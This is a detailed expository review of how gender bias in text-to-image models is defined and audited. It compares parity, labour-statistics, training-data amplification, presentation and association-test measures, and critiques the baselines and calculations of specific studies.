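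Some of those failures could be due to chance, because 50 images give an imprecise estimate of p. If women made up half of an occupation and a model drew them with a probability of exactly one half, the share of women in 50 images would fall within the 5-point band only about 52% of the time. If both figures were 10%, it would do so about 77% of the time. Over 43 occupations, a perfectly matched model should therefore have passed on 22 or more, and 7 or 8 is far too few for chance to explain.

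Many, but not all, of the gaps exaggerated a real imbalance. DALL-E 2 drew too few women as bus drivers and too many as primary school teachers. It also drew too few as bartenders, although women were 57% of US bartenders in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Stable Diffusion drew a larger share of women among pilots and police officers than in the actual workforce, contrary to the stereotype. Naik and Nushi add that matching the statistics would not make a model fair, since the real distributions are themselves biased.

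In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, Contreras (2025) ran a broader audit with a benchmark from the company Aymara. The models included OpenAI's GPT Image 1, three versions of Google's Imagen 4, and Amazon's Nova Canvas. Each of the 75 prompts described a person at work in a different profession. A third of the professions were stereotypically male, a third stereotypically female, and a third neither. Each model made one image per prompt, for a total of 965 images after ten refusals. A language model judged whether each figure was a man, and it agreed with a human rater on 135 of 140 images.

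The paper reports shares of men. The table converts them to shares of women by assuming that every figure not judged to be a man is a woman.

| Type of profession | Women in US workforce | Women in global workforce | Women in images | Gap from US (points) | Gap from global (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 18.9% | 15.5% | 7.0% | −11.9 | −8.5 |
| Neither | 50.2% | 47.3% | 31.7% | −18.5 | −15.6 |
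| Stereotypically female | 83.0% | 80.3% | 77.5% | −5.5 | −2.8 |

For stereotypically male professions, the images showed a statistically significant excess of men compared with both the US and the global figures. Contreras concludes that the models exaggerate these stereotypes. For stereotypically female professions, the gap was not statistically significant against either. The paper says that images of those professions showed 5.61 points fewer men than the US data, but its own averages show more men in the images (22.5%) than in the workforce (17.0%). The −5.61 is probably a negative amount of exaggeration, meaning that the images were less stereotyped than the workforce, and the text misdescribes it.

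Contreras compared the professions with no strong stereotype only with an even split and left them out of the tests for exaggeration, although they have the largest gap in the table between the images and the workforce. In all three groups, the images show a smaller share of women than the US workforce, so the main pattern looks like a general shift towards men. The images also exaggerate stereotypes somewhat, since the male- and female-stereotyped groups are 70.5 points apart in the images and 64 points apart in the workforce. Kay and colleagues found the same combination in search results from 2013. It would explain why the images depart further from the statistics for male-stereotyped jobs, where the two errors add up, than for female-stereotyped ones, where they offset each other.

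The audit's correlations were 0.87 with the US figures and 0.89 with the global ones, which Contreras takes to suggest that the models closely mirror society. Much of the strength of these correlations comes from the choice of professions. A list made up largely of strongly male and strongly female jobs will produce a high correlation if a model merely distinguishes between the two. Within each of the three groups, the correlation with US figures was between 0.39 and 0.55. These values are lower partly because of noise, since each profession had at most 13 images, one from each model.

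Contreras also gave each model a score for relative exaggeration. The score compares the distance of the images from an even split, d_M, with the distance of the workforce from an even split, d_L:

exaggeration (%) = (d_M / d_L − 1) × 100

In male-stereotyped jobs, men made up 81.1% of the US workforce but 96% of the figures generated by Runway's Gen-4 model. These shares are 31.1 and 46 percentage points above an even split, so Gen-4 exaggerated the imbalance by 48%. It exaggerated the imbalance in female-stereotyped jobs by about 40%, and its combined score of 44% was the highest of the 13 models. Nova Canvas had the lowest, at −59%.

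Contreras treats that negative score as a success, but it is a failure when measured by the absolute gap from real-world shares. Nova Canvas drew 36% women for jobs in which women are 19% of workers, and 62.5% for jobs in which they are 83%, so it missed by 17 and 20.5 points. Anyone who relies on the accuracy argument should count both gaps as errors, but someone who objects only to exaggeration need not. An audit that uses labour statistics should specify which position it takes.

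### Which country and which year

All of these results depend on r, and the auditor has to decide which people r describes. Contreras uses two baselines, the US workforce and the global one. The global workforce is about 3 points more male in each group of professions, so using it lowers the excess of men in male-stereotyped jobs from 11.9 points to 8.5 but doesn't change the main finding. For a model with a score near zero, the choice of baseline can change the result from exaggeration to reduction. Imagen 4 Fast scores +0.6% for exaggeration against the US figures and −2.0% against the global ones. Neither score is meaningfully different from zero, and both average a clear exaggeration for male-stereotyped jobs with a clear reduction for female-stereotyped ones.

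A global figure is harder to establish than a national one and describes no particular country, though it seems the natural choice for a product with users around the world. Contreras obtained US and global baselines by asking four language models to find labour statistics and taking the median of their answers. The models gave an average of 3.2 estimates per profession for the United States and 2.4 for the world. These estimates usually agreed to within a few points, but that is only limited reassurance because several language models can repeat the same mistaken figure.

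The real-world share also depends on which year's figures are used. Gupta and Brown put women at 34% of judges, using the 2023 figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics table for 2025 gives 50.5% for "judges, magistrates, and other judicial workers". A model that drew 34% women would match the earlier figure and fall 16.5 points short of the later one. The judiciary is unlikely to have changed so much in two years. Much of the difference may come from sampling error, since the figures come from a household survey and this occupation has only about 57,000 workers, or from a mismatch between the two categories. Among registered nurses, who number 3.5 million, women's share was 87% in both years.

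An auditor should therefore treat r as an estimate with its own margin of error, especially for small occupations. The audits described here mostly calculate uncertainty for the images and treat the labour figures as exact.

### Which job a prompt refers to

Job titles in prompts often correspond to several official categories. For "cleaner", Gupta and Brown combined two, janitors and housekeepers. The four Stable Diffusion models in their audit drew women in 8% to 20% of the cleaner images. For the model at 20%, the gap from the real-world share depends on which category is used for comparison.

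| Reference for "cleaner" | Women in workforce | Gap if 20% of figures are women (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Janitors and building cleaners | 29% | −9 |
| Weighted average of both categories | 46% | −26 |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 89% | −69 |

Women are under-represented whichever row the auditor uses, as Gupta and Brown point out for the first two. But the gap varies almost eightfold, and with a tolerance of 10 points the model would pass in the first row and fail in the others. A model that drew 46% women would match the average exactly but show 17 points too many women for janitors and 43 points too few for housekeepers, so the direction of its bias would also depend on the row.

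The average depends on how many people do each job. A figure of 46% implies about five janitors for every two housekeepers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics table for 2025 lists 2.34 million janitors, 36.2% of them women, and 1.39 million maids and housekeepers, 86.4% of them women. Weighting by those numbers gives about 55%, 9 points above the audit's reference figure.

One possible remedy is to sort the images by what they show. An auditor could compare the share of women among people shown mopping office corridors with the share among real janitors, and do the same for people shown making hotel beds and real housekeepers. But a model that drew only janitors, 29% of them women, would appear perfectly accurate even though it left out housekeepers, most of whom are women.

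The term "scientist" raises the same problem with more categories. Gupta and Brown used 48% as their benchmark, the share of women across life, physical and social science occupations. They estimate the share at about 20% for physicists, 50% for biologists and 75% for psychologists. The models drew women in 1% to 18% of the images. The 18% figure is 30 points below the share for the whole field but only about 2 points below the share for physicists, so the measured bias depends heavily on which group is the benchmark.

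The broad category also includes non-scientists. In the 2025 table, it contains 1.86 million workers, of whom 49.4% are women and about a third are technicians, research assistants, or health and safety staff. A narrower category might fit the prompt better, but the Bureau publishes no percentages for occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers, such as astronomers and physicists (24,000). Floral designers, at 49,000, also fall below the cut-off, so an auditor who repeated Gupta and Brown's work with the 2025 table would have no current r for "florist", one of their 20 occupations.

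The problem extends to ordinary words such as "teacher", for which 55% of the people Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew were women. In the 2025 figures, women are 97.1% of preschool and kindergarten teachers, 79.2% of elementary and middle school teachers, 56.5% of secondary school teachers and 52.3% of postsecondary teachers. The share of women in the images is therefore about 42 points below the real share for preschool and kindergarten teachers, but within 3 points of it for secondary and postsecondary teachers. A more specific prompt, such as "a secondary school teacher", would remove the ambiguity, but the audit would no longer test the word that most people are likely to type.

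### Prompts that have no reference population

In *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) define representational bias as the under-representation of a group compared with "real world prevalences". However, they test for it against an even split.

Their prompts help to explain the change. They asked DALL-E 3, Stable Diffusion XL and Midjourney 6.1 for portraits of "a person", "a warm person" and "a competent person", with 64 images per prompt from each model. For "a person", the real-world share of women is close to one half anyway, but there are no census figures for the share of women among warm or competent people.

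Across the three models, women made up 73% of the figures for "a person", 71% for "a warm person" and 23% for "a competent person". In Stable Diffusion XL, adding the word "competent" to "a person" cut the share from 87.5% to zero. An auditor can see a problem here without knowing r for either prompt, because no plausible difference in competence between women and men could justify so large a change. But the comparison does not establish what the share for "a competent person" should be.

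The same difficulty arises with "a confident person". The psychological model that Weinmann and colleagues use counts confidence as part of competence, and Naik and Nushi included "self-confident" among their trait prompts without any real-world figure to compare the results with. Using women's share of the whole population, about half, as the benchmark would assume that women and men are equally likely to be confident, which the population figure cannot show.

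Another option is to use a survey. If equal numbers of women and men take a questionnaire, and a proportion c_w of the women and c_m of the men score above a cut-off for confidence, then

r = c_w / (c_w + c_m)

Suppose that 30% of women and 40% of men pass the cut-off, so r is 43%. If a stricter cut-off admits 5% of women and 10% of men, r is 33%. These percentages are invented, but they show that r can depend on how confident someone must be to count as "a confident person", which ordinary usage does not settle. The survey would also measure how people describe themselves, and equally confident women and men may answer differently.

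The auditor could instead ask observers which people seem confident and calculate the share of women among those they pick. But if the observers tend to overlook confidence in women, the reference will contain the stereotype that the audit is meant to detect, and a model with the same stereotype will match it. Without better data, most auditors will probably use the equal-share definition, as Weinmann and colleagues did.

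## The view that bias is what a model adds to its training data

The training-data definition compares a model's images with the images its developers trained it on. If 20% of the training pictures of engineers show women and the model also draws women 20% of the time, it has no bias by this definition. If it draws them 5% of the time, the extra skew is bias, which researchers usually call bias amplification. Unlike labour statistics, training data can supply a comparison even for a prompt like "a confident person", if enough captions contain those words.

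This definition helps decide who should fix a skew, and how. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) point out in *How I Met Your Bias* that comparing images with real-world statistics can't show whether a model amplified the bias in its data or merely copied it. The remedy for a copied bias is to change the data, but if the model amplified the bias, better data may not be enough, and the developers also need to examine how they train the model and generate images from it.

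### Calculating amplification

The most detailed study of this kind is by Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2024), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*. For each occupation, they calculated

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T is the percentage in the training images. Each term is a parity gap, so A is the gap in the output minus the gap in the data. A positive value means amplification, and a negative one means that the model reduced the skew.

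In the paper's opening example, women are about 25% of the engineers in the model's training images and 10% of those it generates. These shares are 25 and 40 points below parity, so A is 15 points. In the full results, A is larger for one version of the model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. Women were 20.6% of the engineers in the training sample but 2.6% of those generated from the prompt "a photo of the face of an engineer", so A is 47.4 − 29.4 = 18 points.

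The formula understates the change when the majority gender switches. Women were 30.2% of writers in the training sample and 73.3% of those generated from the same prompt. The share moved by 43 points, but A is only 3.5 because it compares the two figures' distances from an even split, which are 19.8 and 23.3 points. Seshadri and colleagues therefore excluded occupations that switched direction. This avoids misleading scores but also removes some of the largest changes. Supervisors, for example, were 65.2% women in the training sample and between 5% and 18% in the images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, depending on the prompt.

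### The bias amplification paradox

The paradox in the paper's title is that a model would exaggerate the skews in its training data even though training rewards it for matching that data. Seshadri and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which were trained on images and captions from LAION-5B, a public collection gathered from the web. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 images with each of four prompts. For comparison, they randomly sampled 500 training images per occupation from those whose captions contained the job title. They kept only images with a single face whose gender a classifier could assign with at least 90% confidence.

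On this first comparison, Stable Diffusion 1.4 amplified bias by an average of 12.57 points. But the captions differed from the prompts in ways that could inflate the result. About 60% of the captions indicated gender through a word such as "female", a pronoun or a first name, while the prompts never did. Captions were also more likely to indicate gender when it was unusual for the job. For example, they did so for 68% of female mechanics and 30% of male ones.

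Removing training captions that indicate gender can lower the measured amplification even though the generated images stay the same. Women were 17.6% of the mechanics in the training sample and 1.6% of those Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated for the "face" prompt, an amplification of 16 percentage points. If an auditor removes the captions that indicate gender, 32% of the women and 70% of the men remain. Women's share of the mechanics in the sample then falls to about 8.9%, and amplification falls to about 7 points.

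Seshadri and colleagues made this correction for every occupation. In a second correction, they replaced the random sample with the 500 captions closest in meaning and wording to each prompt. For "president", the model mostly drew heads of state, while randomly chosen captions often referred to the heads of companies and associations. The closest captions, like the images, mostly described heads of state. The researchers then combined the two corrections.

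| Training images used for comparison | Stable Diffusion 1.4, "a photo of the face of…" | Stable Diffusion 1.4, "a portrait photo of…" | Stable Diffusion 1.4, all four prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.5, all four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random captions naming the occupation | 10.24 | 17.57 | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Captions that do not indicate gender | 6.49 | 13.58 | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 3.59 | 12.62 | 6.76 | 6.01 |
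| Both corrections | 1.11 | 8.72 | 4.35 | 3.59 |

The figures are average amplification in percentage points. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the corrections together removed about two-thirds of the amplification. The remainder was statistically distinguishable from zero for two of the four prompts, including the "portrait" prompt.

Finally, they removed the mismatch by using the training captions as prompts, and average amplification fell to 0.68 points. That average is misleadingly low because more than half of the captions specified a gender, and the generated images matched it 98% of the time. For captions that did not indicate gender, amplification was 2.05 points. Paraphrasing the captions gave similar results, so the model was probably not just reproducing memorised images.

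Most of the apparent amplification therefore came from comparing prompts with differently worded captions. But these corrections do not change what users see. Someone who types "an engineer" still gets a smaller share of women than appears in the full set of training pictures of engineers. Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not close the gap between training captions and the prompts people write, and suggest rewriting captions to resemble real prompts.

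The study also shows that an auditor has to choose T, much as one who uses labour statistics has to choose r. The matched captions are better for testing whether the model added a skew of its own, and the full set for measuring how the output differs from everything the developers supplied. The result also depends on the prompt. With the random sample, the "portrait" prompt for an attorney amplified bias by 19.8 points, while the "face" prompt reduced it by 13.6.

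### How well training data predict a model's skew

In *Fair Diffusion*, Friedrich and colleagues had already compared images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 1.8 million images from LAION, which they selected by similarity to the prompt rather than by searching the captions. They found that the model amplified the data's gender bias for 56% of occupations, reflected it for 22% and reduced it for 22%. They could not trace these differences between the data and the output to one component, partly because Stable Diffusion interprets prompts with CLIP, a separate model with its own training data and biases.

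Later work covers far more concepts. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label nearly 200 million people in an earlier LAION collection. The software labelled about 42% as men and 35% as women, with the rest mostly unclear. For each of more than 2,000 occupations, social roles and traits, they calculated the share of women in images whose captions contained the word, leaving out images that showed both men and women. They compared these shares with those in images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4.

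The correlation was 0.80, and a straight line based on the training shares explained about 64% of the variation in the models' output. This is strong evidence that skews in the data carry over into the images, even though the two models were trained on subsets of LAION-5B rather than on the collection that Girrbach and colleagues labelled.

It does not show that the models added the other 36%. That remainder could also include labelling errors, indirect associations between words and the mismatch between captions and prompts. A perfect fit would not rule out amplification either. As with workforce figures, a model's output can lie exactly on a straight line and still exaggerate every imbalance.

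### Amplification inside diffusion models

Researchers can avoid mismatched text by training models without text. Two teams did this with CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs already labelled by gender. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* reports only small changes between the training data and the output. For a group of attributes including "male", the average change was 0.71 percentage points. Attributes that are matters of degree, such as "smiling" and "young", changed by 3.25 points on average, partly because slight differences can move many images across a classifier's dividing line.

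In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025) found much larger changes in some models. They varied the number of encoding blocks, the stages that compress an image into a more abstract form. Women made up 58.3% of the people in the training data.

| Encoding blocks | Women in generated images | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.7% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 60.8% | 2.5 |
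| 4 | 62.8% | 4.5 |
| 5 | 69.6% | 11.3 |
| 6 | 71.2% | 12.8 |

A two-block model with about as many parameters as the six-block one generated 59.2% women, which suggests that depth matters more than size. Hakemi and colleagues argue that more abstract representations merge similar training examples, and that the majority group dominates the result. Women are the majority in CelebA, so amplification here means generating more women.

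The two studies contradict each other less than they appear to. The first varied the width of its models rather than their depth, and found smaller changes in the larger diffusion model. Both used models far simpler than a commercial image generator, so neither shows how much a product such as Midjourney amplifies imbalances in its training data.

The settings used to generate images also affect how skewed they are. One setting, guidance, controls how strongly the software pushes an image towards the prompt. In models trained on deliberately skewed data, Roos and colleagues found that weak guidance could make the output less skewed than the data, while strong guidance made it more skewed. When they asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for portraits of a lawyer, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as they increased the number of steps used to remove noise.

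The same trained model can therefore amplify bias at one setting and reduce it at another. This makes it harder to assign responsibility, because the user or a company that builds a product on the model may choose the settings. Seshadri and colleagues used the default settings throughout, so some of the amplification left after their corrections may come from those settings.

### Two quantities called amplification

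Other researchers use "amplification" when comparing images with the workforce. Gupta and Brown use "amplification gap" for p − r, women's share of the images minus their share of the workforce. This gap is also large when images reverse a stereotype. For example, they report that women are 74% of US teachers but 17% of the teachers drawn by Stable Diffusion 2.1, a gap of −57 points. Smith and colleagues define amplification as a departure from the training data, but their examples include the paper by Bianchi and colleagues, which used real-world statistics. Smith and colleagues also cite the fall in women's share of engineers from 25% to 10% without mentioning that it disappears when the captions match the prompts.

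The two quantities can lead to opposite conclusions. The table shows the results of applying the formula from Seshadri and colleagues twice, first with their random training sample and then with Gupta and Brown's US workforce figures in place of T. The first two rows use invented output shares, and the last two use real results.

| Images | Women in images | Women in training sample | Women in workforce | Amplification of training data (points) | Amplification of workforce (points) |
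|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots, invented | 9% | 30.4% | 9% | +21.4 | 0 |
| CEOs, invented | 15% | 15% | 31% | 0 | +16 |
| Pilots, Stable Diffusion 1.4, "portrait" prompt | 12.2% | 30.4% | 9% | +18.2 | −3.2 |
| CEOs, Stable Diffusion 1.5, "at work" prompt | 18.5% | 15% | 31% | −3.5 | +12.5 |

In the third row, the share of women in the model's images is far lower than in its training data but slightly higher than among real pilots. In the fourth, it is slightly higher than in the training data but far lower than among real company heads. A claim that a model "amplifies gender bias" is therefore incomplete without a stated baseline, such as the training data or the real workforce.

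Other studies use different baselines. Mandal, Leavy and Little (2024), in *Generated Bias*, measure amplification relative to the bias in the text encoder. *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (2024) tests whether bias grows when generated images replace real ones in later training data, and finds no consistent increase.

### Hidden data and faithful copies

Outsiders cannot apply this definition when a developer keeps its training data private, as the companies behind GPT Image, Gemini and Midjourney do. An auditor can measure G for these products but not T. Even for Stable Diffusion, auditors can inspect only some of the training data, because the data used to train its CLIP text encoder are not public. LAION-5B had also become unavailable by the time Seshadri and colleagues published their paper.

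A more basic objection is that a model can score zero by copying a severe skew. If no training image of a mechanic shows a woman and the model never draws one, then A = 50 − 50 = 0, although the parity gap is at its maximum. Seshadri and colleagues note that preserving the bias in the data may be undesirable. They define bias as a departure from an even split and use amplification to study how a model changes that bias.

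A developer may still be responsible for skewed images when the score is zero. A zero suggests that the skew came from the data, but the developer usually chose the data and decided to release the model. The score is more useful for choosing a remedy than for deciding whether the images are acceptable.

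## Definitions based on how men and women are depicted

Suppose women are half of the doctors a model draws, half of real doctors and half of the doctors in its training images. The parity gap, the real-world gap and the amplification score are then all zero. But if the women in the model's pictures smile and look down while the men hold instruments, most people would still see a difference in how they are depicted, which counting women and men cannot detect.

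Image generators can produce nearly equal numbers of men and women but depict them differently. When Weinmann and colleagues asked DALL-E 3 for portraits of "a person", 48.4% of the figures were women. When they asked for "a man" and "a woman", the men's faces filled more of the picture and the women tilted their heads further to the side. Both differences were larger in DALL-E 3 than in the other two models they tested. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) reports a similar contrast in pictures of people at work. Women were 52.6% of the figures from Ideogram, another image generator, but 74.5% of the women smiled, compared with 33.3% of the men.

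Researchers call bias in how men and women are depicted "presentational bias", to distinguish it from "representational bias", which they measure by counting how many of each appear. They measure presentational bias in several ways, which do not always give the same result.

### Shares and presentation in the same images

*Smiling Women Pitching Down* (2023) examined how often women appeared and how they were depicted in 15,300 DALL-E 2 images of 153 occupations. It compared the images with 2021 census figures on the workforce and with Google Images. DALL-E 2 exaggerated existing imbalances by showing too few women in male-dominated occupations and too many in female-dominated ones. It also showed more women than men smiling and with their heads tipped downwards, particularly in female-dominated occupations. Both biases were stronger than in Google Images.

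DALL-E 2 dates from 2022, so these results are weak evidence about current models. A census records women's share of nurses but not how often nurses smile, so Google Images is the only comparison for how men and women are depicted. Kay and colleagues found that Google Images is also skewed.

The share of women in each job can also distort a measure of how women and men are depicted. Suppose that 80% of nurses and 20% of engineers smile in a model's pictures, whatever their gender, and that women are 90% of the nurses and 10% of the engineers. With 100 pictures of each job, 74% of the women smile but only 26% of the men do. The 48-point gap comes entirely from the different jobs women and men are shown in, so an auditor needs to compare women and men within the same occupation.

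The result also depends on how the auditor measures a smile. Weinmann and colleagues had planned to count smiling faces, but every man and woman in the DALL-E 3 portraits smiled, and only two people in the Midjourney portraits did. A count would have shown almost no gender difference in either model. They measured the curve of the lips instead and found that women smiled more intensely in the two models that drew smiles, averaging 16.6 degrees against 14.0 for men. Because they chose this measure after seeing the images, the finding is weaker evidence than the result of a planned test.

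### Clothing and the GEP score

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models*, avoided judging gender from appearance by stating it in the prompt. They asked for "a woman" or "a man" in 16 situations, such as riding a bike or sitting at a table. Annotators then checked each image for 15 items of clothing and accessories, including dresses, suits, ties and boots. For each item j, the gap is

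v_j = f_wj − f_mj

where f_wj is the proportion of images from "a woman" prompts that contain the item, and f_mj is the same proportion for "a man". The GEP score, short for gender presentation differences, is the average size of the n gaps:

GEP = (|v_1| + |v_2| + … + |v_n|) / n

A score of 0 means every item appears equally often with both genders. Zhang and colleagues calculated the score separately for prompts that didn't specify clothing and prompts that named an item, such as "a man in boots standing on a skateboard".

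| Model | GEP score, clothing left open | GEP score, clothing named in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| CogView2 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| DALL-E 2 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

When prompts did not specify clothing, dresses and skirts appeared more often with women, and suits, shirts and slacks with men. Jeans appeared more often with women in DALL-E 2 but with men in Stable Diffusion.

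CogView2 has the best score in the table, 0.02, but the items appeared in only 6% of its images on average, and its images matched the prompts least well. The sample was also small, with 80 images per gender. For an item that appears in 6% of images, chance would produce an average gap of about 0.03 between genders, so a score of 0.02 is no evidence of a difference.

A single average also doesn't show which items account for the difference. Over 15 items, a score of 0.07 could mean a gap of 7 points on every item, or gaps of just over 50 points on two items and none on the rest. Zhang and colleagues report the gap for each item too, which is more informative.

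They also adapted the score to measure which gender the images from a neutral prompt more closely resemble. They used Stable Diffusion to generate 20 images for each of the prompts "a lawyer", "a male lawyer" and "a female lawyer", and compared how often suits, shirts, ties and glasses appeared. The distance from "a lawyer" was 0.13 for the male version and 0.35 for the female one, mainly because the female lawyers wore ties and glasses less often.

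### Objects, layout and the neutral prompt

Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, extended this comparison from clothing to the whole picture. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1 with about 73,000 sets of three prompts that differed only in the word for the person, for example "person", "woman" and "man". The images in each set started from the same random noise, so any difference between them came from that word.

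Under one definition, a model is gender-biased if its images for neutral prompts consistently resemble its images for one gender more than those for the other, or if particular objects tend to appear more often with one gender.

Neutral images were slightly closer to the masculine version than to the feminine one in every model and every set of prompts. For prompts based on one collection of web captions, Stable Diffusion 2.0's neutral images had an average CLIP similarity of 0.817 to the masculine images and 0.797 to the feminine ones. On a measure of layout and structure, the figures were 0.571 and 0.543. It is unclear how much of this difference a viewer would notice.

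The result may also overlap with the female share, because if "a person" usually produces a man, the picture will look more like the one for "a man". Wu and colleagues trace the pattern to the text encoder, because the numbers that represent the neutral prompt are already closer to those for the masculine prompt before any image is generated. This makes the encoder a plausible source, but changing those numbers and generating the images again would be a stronger test.

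For the second part, software identified the objects in each picture, and Wu and colleagues calculated the share of each object's appearances that came from masculine rather than feminine prompts. A score of 0.5 means no skew. For Stable Diffusion 2.0 and captions from the Flickr30k photo collection, the scores included 0.11 for "family", 0.22 for "salad", 0.31 for "child", 0.86 for "golfer" and 0.91 for "baseball team".

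In most of the prompt sets, the frequency of objects named in the prompt did not differ significantly by gender, but the frequencies of clothing, belongings and backgrounds that the model added itself differed significantly in all of the sets. Wu and colleagues therefore advise users to name the objects they want.

### Association tests

*T2IAT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adapts the Implicit Association Test from psychology, in which people sort words or pictures into categories as fast as they can. Researchers treat quicker pairings, such as "woman" with "family", as a sign of a mental association. An image generator has no reaction time to measure, so T2IAT uses similarity between images instead.

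To compare careers with family, an auditor first generates images from neutral prompts on each topic, then repeats the prompts with male and female words added. CLIP converts every image into a list of numbers, which allows the auditor to calculate how similar any two images are. For a neutral image x,

association(x) = average similarity to the male versions − average similarity to the female versions

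The test statistic, S, is the average association of the career images minus the average association of the family images. Dividing S by the standard deviation of the associations gives an effect size, d. To check whether the result could be due to chance, the auditor shuffles the images between the two topics many times and counts how often the shuffled difference is larger than the real one.

Wang and colleagues ran eight such tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1. These are three of them:

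| Comparison | Attributes | S | p-value | Effect size d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careers and family | Male, female | 0.026 | below 0.001 | 0.64 |
| Science and arts | Male, female | 0.019 | 0.200 | 0.19 |
| Flowers and insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 0.033 | below 0.001 | 1.49 |

Careers were more strongly associated with men than family was. Science was also more strongly associated with men than arts were, but this difference was not statistically significant. The two raw differences were similar, but the science and arts images varied more than twice as much as the career and family images, which made the effect size much smaller.

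S compares two topics, so a score near zero does not mean that the images are balanced. If the science images and the arts images leaned equally towards men, S would be zero. In Wang and colleagues' example images, almost all the neutral science pictures show boys. An auditor who counted the boys and girls in them would report a severe skew, although the result of the association test on science was not significant.

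### Differences in quality and accuracy

Some auditors look for bias in how well a model works. They give it matching prompts about women and men, then compare the quality of the images or how often the images contain what the prompt asked for. If a model follows 95 of 100 prompts about male surgeons but only 70 of 100 about female surgeons, the accuracy gap is 25 percentage points, even if every figure has the gender the user requested. Wu and colleagues' table of earlier methods lists few that test performance. One is Naik and Nushi's second set of prompts, which named both a gender and a profession.

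The second column of GEP scores also measures depiction, by comparing how often women and men appear in the clothes named in the prompt. All three models failed to put men in dresses, and CogView2 and Stable Diffusion often failed to show women wearing ties. DALL-E 2 included the requested item in at least 88% of images on average and had the smallest gender difference.

This seems to conflict with the finding that Stable Diffusion drew named objects about equally often for both genders. The results probably differ because Zhang and colleagues deliberately paired each gender with clothes unusual for it, while the captions Wu and colleagues used mostly named everyday things such as guitars, umbrellas and parks. An auditor who tests only ordinary requests could miss failures that appear when a user asks for something unconventional.

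As with female shares, gaps in opposite directions can cancel when averaged over prompts. For example, a model that never draws men in dresses or women in ties may look equally accurate for both genders. The GEP score avoids this by averaging the sizes of the gaps, regardless of direction.

### Rival definitions or parts of one concept

Weinmann and colleagues define algorithmic bias to include both the shares of men and women and how they are presented, which seems the better definition. A parity gap describes who appears in a model's images and a GEP score describes how they look, so an auditor can report both for the same model without contradiction. Both are necessary because, in the Weinmann study, Stable Diffusion XL had the most uneven shares for "a person" but no gender difference in how much of the picture the face filled, while DALL-E 3 had nearly equal shares and the largest difference.

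The measures conflict when a developer can improve only one of them, or when someone combines them into a single verdict. A developer could bring the share of female doctors to 50% by adding "female" to half of the prompts. If that word also leads the model to produce wider smiles and tilted heads, the parity gap closes but the number of stereotyped pictures grows. Whether the model has become less biased then depends on how much weight each measure should get, which none of these methods can determine.

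### From an association to a harm

Representational harm is harm done by how a group is depicted, and a high association score does not necessarily indicate it. The flower test's effect size was more than twice that for careers and family, yet nobody is harmed when a model makes flowers look more pleasant than insects. Wang and colleagues accept a difference as bias only if a model's owners and users can justify calling it a stereotype. Wu and colleagues similarly write that an association between women and dresses may be harmless while one between women and kitchens might not be, and their method flags both.

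Part of an association score may also come from the encoder used to measure it. *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness* tested CLIP itself and found that it links men with careers and women with family, with an effect size of 0.58. That is close to the 0.64 that Wang and colleagues obtained when they used CLIP to compare Stable Diffusion's images. The two tests differ in design, so one score can't simply be subtracted from the other, but an auditor could repeat the test with another encoder to see whether the result is similar.

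Showing harm requires evidence about the people who see the pictures. *Online images amplify gender bias* describes an experiment in which some participants looked up occupations as images and others as text. Those who saw images reported stronger gender associations afterwards. The average difference over 54 occupations was 0.06 on the study's scale, but for "model" the rating moved from −0.32 to −0.62, where negative values mean female. The experiment used ordinary online images and measured which gender people linked with a job, so it supports concern about skewed shares of men and women more directly than concern about smiles or clothing. For concerns about depiction, Weinmann and colleagues rely on older research in which viewers judged unsmiling faces to be more dominant, and in which the size of a face affected how competent the person seemed.

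### How much difference to accept

Zhang and colleagues write of "differences" rather than "bias" because they do not assume that women and men should wear the same clothes equally often, and they had no data on what people actually wear. Weinmann and colleagues take equality as their reference and count any statistically significant difference between women and men as presentational bias. With enough images, even a difference too small to see would be statistically significant and so count as bias.

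Measuring bias against a real-world reference would lead to a different conclusion. Weinmann and colleagues cite a study of a century of yearbook photographs in which women smiled more than men, and other research suggesting that the difference grows when women know someone is watching. A model that drew women with wider smiles could therefore be matching real portraits. People who want accurate images might accept that, but those who think the photographs themselves record an unequal social expectation would not.

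By convention, an effect size (d) of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. These labels describe how far apart two sets of scores are, not whether the gap is acceptable. An auditor who fails a model at 0.5 still has to explain why a gap of that size is unacceptable for careers and family when a gap three times as large is acceptable for flowers and insects.

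## How the same images pass one audit and fail another

Two auditors can use the same images and labels, agree on the female share, p, and still disagree about whether a model is biased, because one compares p with one half and the other with the reference share, r. For most occupations, no set of images can meet both targets exactly.

### The limit on meeting both targets

For any female share,

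|p − 0.5| + |p − r| ≥ |r − 0.5|

The left-hand side is the parity gap plus the size of the real-world gap, and the right-hand side is the distance between the two targets. The inequality holds because one half, p and r are points on a line, and going from one half to r through p can't be shorter than going directly.

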